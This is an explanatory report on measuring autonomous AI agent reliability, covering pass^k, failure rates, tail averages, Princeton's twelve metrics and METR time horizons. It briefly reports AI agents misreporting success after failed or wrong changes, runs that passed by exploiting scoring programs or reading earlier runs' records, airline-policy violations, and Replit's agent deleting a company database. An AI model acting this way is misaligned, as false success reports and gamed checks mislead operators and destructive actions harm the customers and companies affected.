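# Measuring how autonomous AI agents fail over time

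## What an average success rate leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. A customer-service agent, for instance, reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the shop's returns policy and issues a refund. Companies leave such agents running for weeks or months, across thousands of requests, often with nobody watching each step. An operator needs to know how often the agent will fail over that time, how much damage the failures will do and whether anyone can predict them. Most published scores give only the share of tasks that an agent completed, usually in a single attempt at each, soon after its developers had set it up.

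Such scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how they work. Each task has defined inputs and success criteria, an agent attempts it one or more times, and a grader scores each attempt, or run. The grader should check the outcome, because an agent can say it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The score belongs to the model together with its harness, the software that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after engineers fixed faulty grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness. The mean success rate, also written pass@1, is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks.

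In a well-made benchmark, every run starts with nothing left over from earlier runs. Anthropic recommends this because leftovers can spoil the next run or help it unfairly. In some internal tests, Claude did better by reading the record of code changes from earlier runs. Clean starts make runs comparable, but they remove much of what happens to an agent in real use. A deployed agent accumulates memory, including notes and summaries that may be wrong and that later decisions build on. Its tools change when a supplier renames a field or redesigns a website. The provider may update the model, and customers send requests that nobody thought to put in the test.

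An agent's performance at setup, with fresh memory and known inputs, is weak evidence of how it will perform in its sixth month. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises several widely used benchmarks for reporting "single-run success rates under idealized conditions". Repeating the runs addresses only the first part of this criticism, because each run still starts with fresh memory and known inputs.

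"Worst case" has at least three meanings in this field, and each requires different evidence. It can mean the worst of several runs, such as the attempt that went most wrong when an agent was given the same job eight times. It can also mean the most harmful failures in ordinary use, which an evaluator can rank only with some scale of harm and, usually, after observing a great deal of operation. In computer security it tends to mean the input, perhaps from an attacker, that makes the system fail as badly as it can. Evaluators have to search deliberately for that input and can rule it out only with a proof. From here on, this report uses "worst-case reliability" to mean how often and how badly an agent fails in its worst runs or periods of ordinary use, not a guarantee against every possible input.

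### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what happens when an agent attempts the same task k times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. It suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where an agent needs to handle the same request correctly every time. The two measures are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises or stays level while pass^k falls or stays level.

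Suppose a test has ten tasks and two agents each average 80%. Agent A always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.8. Agent A's pass^8 is 0.80, because repeating the tasks doesn't change its results. Agent B's is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. But Agent B has the higher pass@8, within a few millionths of 1, while Agent A's is still 0.80.

Which agent is better depends on the job. An operator who knows which two tasks A always fails can give them to a person and rely on A for the rest. That doesn't work with B, which might fail on any request. But if an easy check can catch bad attempts and trigger a retry, B will eventually finish every task, while A will still fail the same two.

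Pass^k is the average, over tasks, of each task's success probability raised to the power k. Skipping the repeated runs and calculating 0.8⁸ from the average success rate gives the right pass^8 for B but a far too low one for A. Because x^k curves upwards for k above 1, the average of the powers is never smaller than the power of the average, and the two are equal only when every task is equally hard for the agent. For k = 2, the difference is exactly the variance of the success probabilities between tasks. Agent A's probabilities are eight ones and two zeros, with a variance of 0.16, so its pass^2 is 0.8² + 0.16 = 0.80.

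Most agents fall between A and B. An agent that always solves five tasks and solves each of the other five with probability 0.6 also averages 80%, and its pass^8 is 0.51. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time. That calculation holds for a single task. For a set of tasks averaging 75%, pass^3 is at least 42% if the runs are independent.

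Nobody knows a task's true success probability, so evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 16 successes in 20 runs, 12,870 of the 125,970 possible groups of eight are all successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 0.10. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k), which takes away the groups that contain only failures. The evaluator then averages over tasks.

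Raising a task's observed success rate to the power k gives 0.17 in this example, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this estimate of pass^k is too high on average. If an agent solves a task half the time, for instance, its true pass^2 is 0.25. With two runs, this method gives 1 if both succeed, 0.25 if one does and 0 if neither does. Those outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the estimate averages 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 1 if both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. Raising the average rate across all tasks to the power k has the opposite error and understates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

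Running each task more times does not replace adding more tasks. Let p be an agent's success probability on a task, V the variance of p between tasks, and W the average of p(1−p) over tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the mean success rate is V/M + W/(MN), and increasing N shrinks only the second term. In a simulated test by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for differences between tasks gave 0.073. A benchmark with few tasks can therefore measure an agent's success rate on those tasks precisely but still predict its performance on a new task poorly.

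### From τ-bench to current models

τ-bench put these ideas to work on simulated customer service. Yao and colleagues wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays the customer and follows hidden instructions, while the agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. A run passes if the final database matches the single correct end state and the agent's messages contain the facts that the customer needed. The agent is free to reach that state by any route. For the main results the experimenters turned off deliberate randomness in the agent's own text and left it on for the customer, so much of the variation between runs probably came from how the customer phrased things.

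OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks in one run. Its retail pass^8 was just under 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%. The measured figure is about twelve times that because the model nearly always succeeded on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, mistakenly quote the 25% as pass@8, which can't be lower than the single-run success rate of 61.2%.

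The early scores also contain errors from the test itself. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A wrong key fails a correct agent every time. An ambiguous task is worse for measuring consistency because it can make a steady agent look erratic. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, notes that even the revised benchmark still has unsolvable tasks and tasks whose correct answer varies. An agent could also pass after returning an item without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study, uses the benchmark's long conversations to measure consistency.

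Leading models now routinely score above 80% in one run on the older airline and retail tasks and on a later telecom support set, according to *τ-knowledge* by Sierra, the company behind τ-bench. A harder successor followed in March 2026. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents its 97 banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules, and even some of its own tools, in about 700 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, scored 25.5% in one run, and no configuration exceeded 13.4% on pass^4. Sierra later measured GPT-5.5 at 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. By 1 December 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the same tasks, was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. The leaderboard gives one score per model and no pass^k, so it is unknown whether consistency has improved at the same rate.

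Two other 2026 benchmarks do repeat their runs. *E-Bench* (2026) runs each multi-step task three times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 business tasks twenty times each, resetting the database before every attempt. The tasks cover retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. The table compares measured pass^k with the value predicted from the average success rate alone, assuming all tasks are equally hard.

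| Test | Model | k | Mean success | Mean to the power k | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail (Yao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 8 | 61.2% | 2.0% | just under 25% |
| τ-Banking (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 37.4% | 2.0% | 20.6% |
| Product tasks (*E-Bench*) | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 73.8% | 40.2% | 58.8% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | below 0.01% | 17.6% |
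| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | below 0.01% | 10.9% |

The business-task rows are the most informative. Each task was run twenty times, so pass^20 is the share of tasks that a model solved every time. Claude Opus 5 did so on nearly half of them, which means it averaged only about 36% on the rest, a profile fairly close to agent A's. Kimi-K3's mean is only nine points lower, but it solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B is closer to agent B. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time, so its results varied between runs on almost four tasks in five. Ranking these models by mean success puts them in the right order but gives little idea of how far apart they are for someone who needs the same job done properly every day.

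Building a good agent is harder still. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build a complete customer-service agent from a business's records, then tests that agent on simulated customers. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, built agents that passed 23.9% of the simulations, compared with 82.2% for a version that experts wrote.

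### Failures accumulate with exposure

Pass^k covers repeated attempts at one task, but a deployed agent handles a stream of different tasks. The natural measures for that case come from reliability engineering. Exposure is the amount of operation over which we count failures, measured in units such as runs, hours or miles. The failure rate, or hazard, is the chance of failing in the next unit of exposure, given no failure so far.

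An agent with a 1% chance of failing on any given day has a 93% chance of getting through a week without failing, a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of getting through a month, and about a 2.5% chance (0.99³⁶⁵) of getting through a year. A week's trial would therefore very likely show no failure, even though the agent would almost certainly fail within a year. Engineers write the same relation as R(t) = e^(−λt), where R(t) is the chance of surviving to time t and λ is a constant failure rate. Khanal and colleagues apply it to agents, replacing time with task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also uses task length in its time horizons.

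An agent's chance of failing on a given day depends on how many requests it handles as well as its failure rate per request. At one failure in 10,000 requests, an agent that handles ten requests a day has about a 0.1% chance of a failure that day, while one that handles 10,000 has a 63% chance.

The formula assumes that every deployment has the same failure rate and that this rate stays constant. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents. Suppose that half of all deployments never fail and the other half have a 2% chance of failing each day. The initial average is still 1% a day, but 50% of deployments now go a year without failing, instead of 2.5%. The error is again raising an average to a power, this time an average across deployments rather than tasks. The rate can also change over time, rising as bad notes accumulate in an agent's memory or falling as operators fix the faults they find.

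A deployed agent's failures may also come in clusters, because one false entry in memory can spoil every later run that relies on it. Li and colleagues reset everything between attempts because pass@k becomes unreliable when runs share data. A deployed agent with a memory isn't reset this way, so its pass^k from the laboratory does not carry over directly to a month of work. Clustering can make months without failures more common than the formula predicts, while making the bad months much worse.

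### How bad the bad runs are

The measures so far count all failures equally. Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of fourteen models by their main fault. In about 3% of them, the agent looked up what it needed but never made the required change. In about 10%, it made a change but the result was wrong, for instance because it updated the wrong record, and sometimes it still reported success. These wrong changes ranged from 2% of failures for Claude Opus 5 to 28% for o3-pro, an older OpenAI model. A success rate scores a missing refund and a refund to the wrong customer both as zero, even though a customer usually complains about a missing refund, while a misdirected one may go unnoticed for months.

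When a run's result can be measured in money or another unit, the severity of the worst runs can be summarized by the tail average, which is the mean result of the worst few percent of runs and is known in finance as conditional value at risk. Suppose an agent earns $100 in each of 95 runs and loses $1,000 in each of another five. Its success rate is 95% and its mean result is $45 a run, but the average of its worst 5% of runs is a $1,000 loss. A second agent that earns exactly $45 every time has the same mean, but its worst 5% also average a $45 gain, so an operator who cannot afford to lose $1,000 should prefer it.

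The average of the worst runs depends on the cut-off, so a report should state both. For the first agent, the worst 10% of runs include five that went well, so the group averages only minus $450. The larger difficulty is that a test may miss the rare losses entirely. If each run has an independent 5% chance of the $1,000 loss, a test of twenty runs has a 36% chance of containing no loss, and the agent then appears to succeed every time and earn $100 a run.

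## Twelve measures of agent reliability from Princeton

Pass^k, failure rates and tail averages each capture one part of how an agent fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure several parts at once. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and calculated twelve metrics for each, in four groups. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it keeps working when the wording, the tools or the data formats change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is defined narrowly as how often an agent breaks the rules of its job and how serious the violations are.

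### Roots in safety engineering

The researchers took the four groups from industries where a failure can kill people. In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires flight-critical software to behave the same way every time, and DO-160 sets tests for equipment under extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. The carmakers' standard SOTIF covers failures that happen even though every part works as designed, such as when conditions exceed a sensor's limits. Nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability and consequences of each. Aviation regulators grade failures by severity and aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

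Engineers in these fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating that probability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed range of operating conditions. Rabanser's team argues that agents have none of these yet, because an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, and the websites and tools it depends on keep changing. The argument is weaker for a single deployment, where the operator can define failure and count the requests that arrive.

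The twelve metrics are therefore substitutes that researchers can calculate today, and none is a failure rate per hour or per request. Each run had a time limit of five or ten minutes, and the researchers left the build-up of errors over long sessions to future work. They still measured setup performance, but with repeats and disturbances added.

### How the researchers ran the tests

The researchers tested every model on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated customer service described above. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors.

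According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, each model attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. Runs can still differ because a busy server groups requests differently each time, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change the model's output. The researchers warn that agents with randomness left on may be less reliable than these results suggest.

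They then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and phrases such as "latest census pls". Software placed between the agent and its tools injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a probability of 0.2 per call. In a third set of runs, they changed the format of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and field names followed a different convention. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

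The study has a public dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, it still listed 15 agents, the newest of which was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May.

The dashboard's τ-bench results seem to come from three runs per task, not five, and the number of runs affects the consistency score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5* page gives a success rate of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to 79.5%. The figures for GPT-5.2, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit the same pattern.

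### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task on which all five runs agree scores 1. A task with four successes in five runs scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. An agent with five, four and three successes on three tasks would score (1 + 0.36 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.47.

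The first version of the study used a faulty formula, which four readers noticed independently. The formula overestimated the variation between five runs by a quarter, and any task on which the runs disagreed then scored zero. The old score was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

An agent that fails every run of every task has perfect consistency under either formula. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest success rate, 12.9%, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest. The researchers wanted a measure that doesn't simply reward capability, and steady failure is at least easy to plan around. But the consistency score means little without the success rate. Faults in the test can also raise the score. Before the final version, a missing software component made the agent fail on every spreadsheet task in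 GAIA, and those failures would have counted as consistent.

The opposite extreme is an agent that succeeds on each task with probability 0.5. Its score ought to be 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They split three to two with probability 0.625, split four to one with probability 0.3125, and all have the same outcome with probability 0.0625. The expected score is therefore 0.625 × 0.04 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.2. With three runs, it is 0.33. In general, an agent with a true consistency of c has an expected score of c + (1 − c)/K after K runs.

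Reversing this relation removes the bias. GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 on GAIA becomes 0.50, assuming five runs, and its 0.83 on τ-bench becomes 0.74 with three. The researchers deliberately chose a formula that describes only the runs they observed. That is defensible for a description, but an operator wants to know what further runs would show, and scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable without the correction.

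The other three consistency metrics measure how much the agent's way of working varies between runs. One compares how often it used each type of action, and another compares the order of the actions. If one run searches, reads, calculates and answers, while a second searches, calculates, reads and answers, the mix is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.5, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible four. The last metric tracks the variation in cost, time and other resources. Agents were much more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for its mix of actions and 0.53 for their order. Variation in the order matters much more to an auditor who has to check the steps than to a customer waiting for a refund.

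### Robustness

All three robustness metrics compare the success rate under a disturbance with the normal one. For rephrased instructions, the formula is

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

where Acc_0 is the success rate with the original wording and Acc_para the rate with the paraphrases. An agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. One that improves from 80% to 84% scores 1, because of the cap.

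Rephrasing separated the models more than the other disturbances did. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores only 0.69 for rephrasing on GAIA, meaning hurried wording cut its success rate from about 47% to about 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months later, scores 0.88. Losses were generally smaller on τ-bench, and the researchers suggest that its narrow set of valid actions limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

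Most models scored close to 1 for injected faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* presents it as a puzzle that agents handle real technical failures but have trouble with wording. The paper's pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the scores are high mainly because the test was mild. After injecting a fault, the testing software itself makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent receives an error only if all three fail, which happens 10.5% of the time. Overall, only about 2% of calls return an error, and an agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of receiving at least one.

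The ratio misses changes that cancel out. If a paraphrase makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the score is still 1, although twenty customers would have had a different result. Weak agents can also score high because they have few successes that could turn into failures. Claude 3 Haiku has a success rate of 20.5% on τ-bench, but its combined robustness is 0.98, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97.

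### Predictability

If operators could predict which runs would fail, they could send those to a person. The researchers split this ability into two parts. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds 80% of the time. To score it, they sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and subtract the average gap between confidence and success rate from 1. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

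The Brier score reflects both, and it alone counts towards the predictability score:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the stated confidence for answer i, between 0 and 1, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents each complete seven of ten tasks. The first reports 70% confidence every time, which gives it perfect calibration, chance-level discrimination and a Brier score of 1 − (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) = 0.79. The second reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration is worse, at 0.875, but its discrimination is perfect and its Brier score is 0.97. The second agent is more useful because its operator can see which three answers to check.

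The researchers found that calibration improved in recent models, with Claude models doing best, while discrimination on GAIA stayed flat or got worse. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57.

Some of the improvement in calibration may not reflect better self-knowledge. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has calibration and Brier scores equal to its success rate, so both rise when it solves more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores about what such an agent would. On GAIA, its success rate is 79.2%, its calibration 0.79 and its Brier score 0.80. On τ-bench, the figures are 80.8%, 0.81 and 0.82. The predictability score is therefore not independent of capability, although the researchers intended all their metrics to be.

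GPT-5.5 shows a more convincing gain. It scores 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination, compared with the 0.73 and 0.57 listed for GPT-5.2 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2* page for τ-bench. GPT-5.5's calibration score is well above its success rate, so constant certainty can't explain it.

### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are:

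R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

Compliance, S_comp, is the share of runs without a violation. To calculate S_harm, the researchers weight the worst violation in each offending run at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, then subtract the average weight from 1. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku* page for τ-bench lists a compliance of 0.359 and a harm score of 0.300, so the model's safety score is 1 − (1 − 0.359) × (1 − 0.300) = 0.55. GPT-5.5, with a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.400, has a safety score of 0.96.

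The airline rules include checking a customer's identity and not changing a booking without consent. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. But GPT-5.5's compliance corresponds to five runs with violations out of 78, with an average severity weight of 0.6, which is possible only if at least one was of high severity. GPT-5.2 had four runs with violations, with an average weight of 0.625.

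The weights may also be too lenient. GPT-4o scored severity from 0 to 10, with instructions to treat 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposed personal data. But the formula treats scores up to 8 as medium or lower.

The overall reliability score excludes safety. The researchers reason that severe violations are rare, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average. They instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a separate, hard limit. This is sensible, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one with a low-severity violation in 4% of runs. A tail average or a count of the most severe violations would be more informative for this purpose.

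The study was also too small to reliably catch very rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in a thousand runs, the chance of seeing it is 0.5% in five runs of one task and 12% in 130 runs, the total from running every τ-bench task five times. The researchers argue that their metrics could have given early warning of three known incidents, including the deletion of a company's database by Replit's coding agent. But they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not test the agents involved.

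### How much reliability has improved

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers conclude that it rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while success rates climbed steadily. The table gives GAIA results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for seven of the models, in order of release.

| Model | Mean success | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
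|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

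Comparing the trends in reliability and mean success directly is misleading because the reliability scale starts so high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time, always reports 50% confidence and performs just as well under disturbance would score at least 0.6. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.69 for reliability and the top-ranked agent scores 0.87, so the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 58%. The shortfall in mean success shrank by 70% between the same agents. By this measure, reliability did improve more slowly, but the difference is much smaller than the slopes on a chart suggest.

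The individual metrics are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was almost the same and its discrimination was slightly lower. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard describes it as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Its overall score rose from 0.72 to 0.79, mostly because GPT-5.2 had scored only 0.62 for injected faults. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a mild test, and it may have a cause other than the faults. The study also tested GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, which may be the predecessor the researchers meant.

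Outcome consistency, probably the most important metric for someone who needs a job done properly every day, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 would add less than 0.05. The researchers advise users to look at the separate metrics and change the weights to suit the job. An agent for brainstorming, for instance, should not produce the same ideas every time.

### The objection that capability is enough

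Separate measures of reliability are useful while models still fail some tasks, because two models with equal success rates can differ as much as agents A and B in the earlier example, where only A always failed the same tasks. The measures might become unnecessary if models could solve every task, since a perfect model is automatically consistent and can report complete confidence and always be right. In an appendix, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes the same point about perfect models, but notes that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

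For outcome consistency, the objection holds when an agent's success rate is close to 100%, but much less so at 80%. If an agent's mean success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 80% success, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so an operator learns a lot by measuring it. At 99%, the score is at least 0.96, so an operator learns little. Most current results are in the range where measuring consistency is useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fewer GAIA tasks than GPT-5.5 but was clearly more consistent.

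We can infer less about the other dimensions from high capability. The researchers point out that a model can do very well on a benchmark's original wording and much worse on a paraphrase. We also can't tell from a 99% success rate whether the remaining 1% are misspelt names or deleted files. The objection is therefore fairly strong for consistency at very high success rates, but weak for robustness and safety.

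### How uncertain the scores are

With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models may be due to chance. Readers can check this with Milletarì and Kundu's framework, which separates differences between tasks from variation between runs and calculates the standard error from the spread of success rates across tasks.

The published scores for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench are enough to calculate the standard error of its mean success rate. With a mean success rate a and an outcome consistency C_out, the variance of the observed task rates is a(1 − a) − (1 − C_out)/4, which for GPT-5.5 is 0.163 − 0.043 = 0.120. Dividing by 25, one less than the number of tasks, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. Treating the 78 runs as independent would give 4.6 points. A rough 95% interval for GPT-5.5's success rate on airline tasks of this kind is 66% to 93%.

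Even endless repeats of the same 26 tasks would reduce the standard error only to about 6.3 points. For GPT-5.5's performance on these particular tasks alone, the standard error is about 2.9 points. Milletarì and Kundu add that repeating runs can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. The airline tasks are those that remained after a check for errors, not a random sample of what airline customers ask.

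The same caution applies to consistency. GPT-5.5 scores 0.83 on τ-bench and GPT-5.2 scores 0.79, but this difference corresponds to unanimous results on 21 tasks instead of 20. Unanimous results can also mislead. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a task with three successes in three runs, yet an agent with a true success probability of 0.8 would produce that result about half the time. With five runs, it would still succeed every time in 33% of cases.

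When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators can compare them much more precisely by taking the difference on each task first. Milletarì and Kundu did this for Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on business tasks. On 104 hotel-booking tasks, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with a standard error of more than three points on each rate. The standard error of the 9.3-point difference would be 4.8 points if the two rates were treated as unrelated, but it is 1.1 points when the results are compared task by task. This comparison also shows that the model did worse on 24 of the tasks after training, which isn't visible in the average.

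Across all the business tasks, the training raised the mean success rate and the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20, but left pass@20 almost unchanged. The model had mostly learned to succeed more consistently at tasks it could already do some of the time. The Princeton researchers were unsure whether consistency has improved so little because it is hard to train or because developers have not yet tried. This result favours the second explanation, though it comes from one fairly small model.

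## METR's task lengths at 50, 80 and 99 percent success

GAIA and the airline tasks measure only how consistently an agent handles a fixed set of tasks. METR, a non-profit, uses the time horizon to measure how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR's statistical model predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one. Higher thresholds matter more when work must be dependable, but they are much harder to measure.

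A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as doing one long task, and the failures accumulate with exposure as described earlier. METR's long tasks are jobs such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

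### From human times to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Because these people are new to the task, METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

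Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, however, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts each task six times independently, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. (A March 2026 analysis by METR gives eight as the typical number of runs.) A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and they rescore those.

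Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its success rate to task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task of length t, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success declines. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so with β = 1 it halves them. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

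p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit on many random resamplings of the task families, the tasks within each family and the runs of each task.

### From four minutes to a working week

Nguyen and Fithian put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at four minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228. On the larger set, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, with an interval from just under 2 hours to 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 18 minutes on the previous set, so the estimate for the same model rose by 55%, mostly because METR had changed the tasks.

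The next models neared or reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, METR had measured human times for just five of those, and none was longer than 30 hours. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls.

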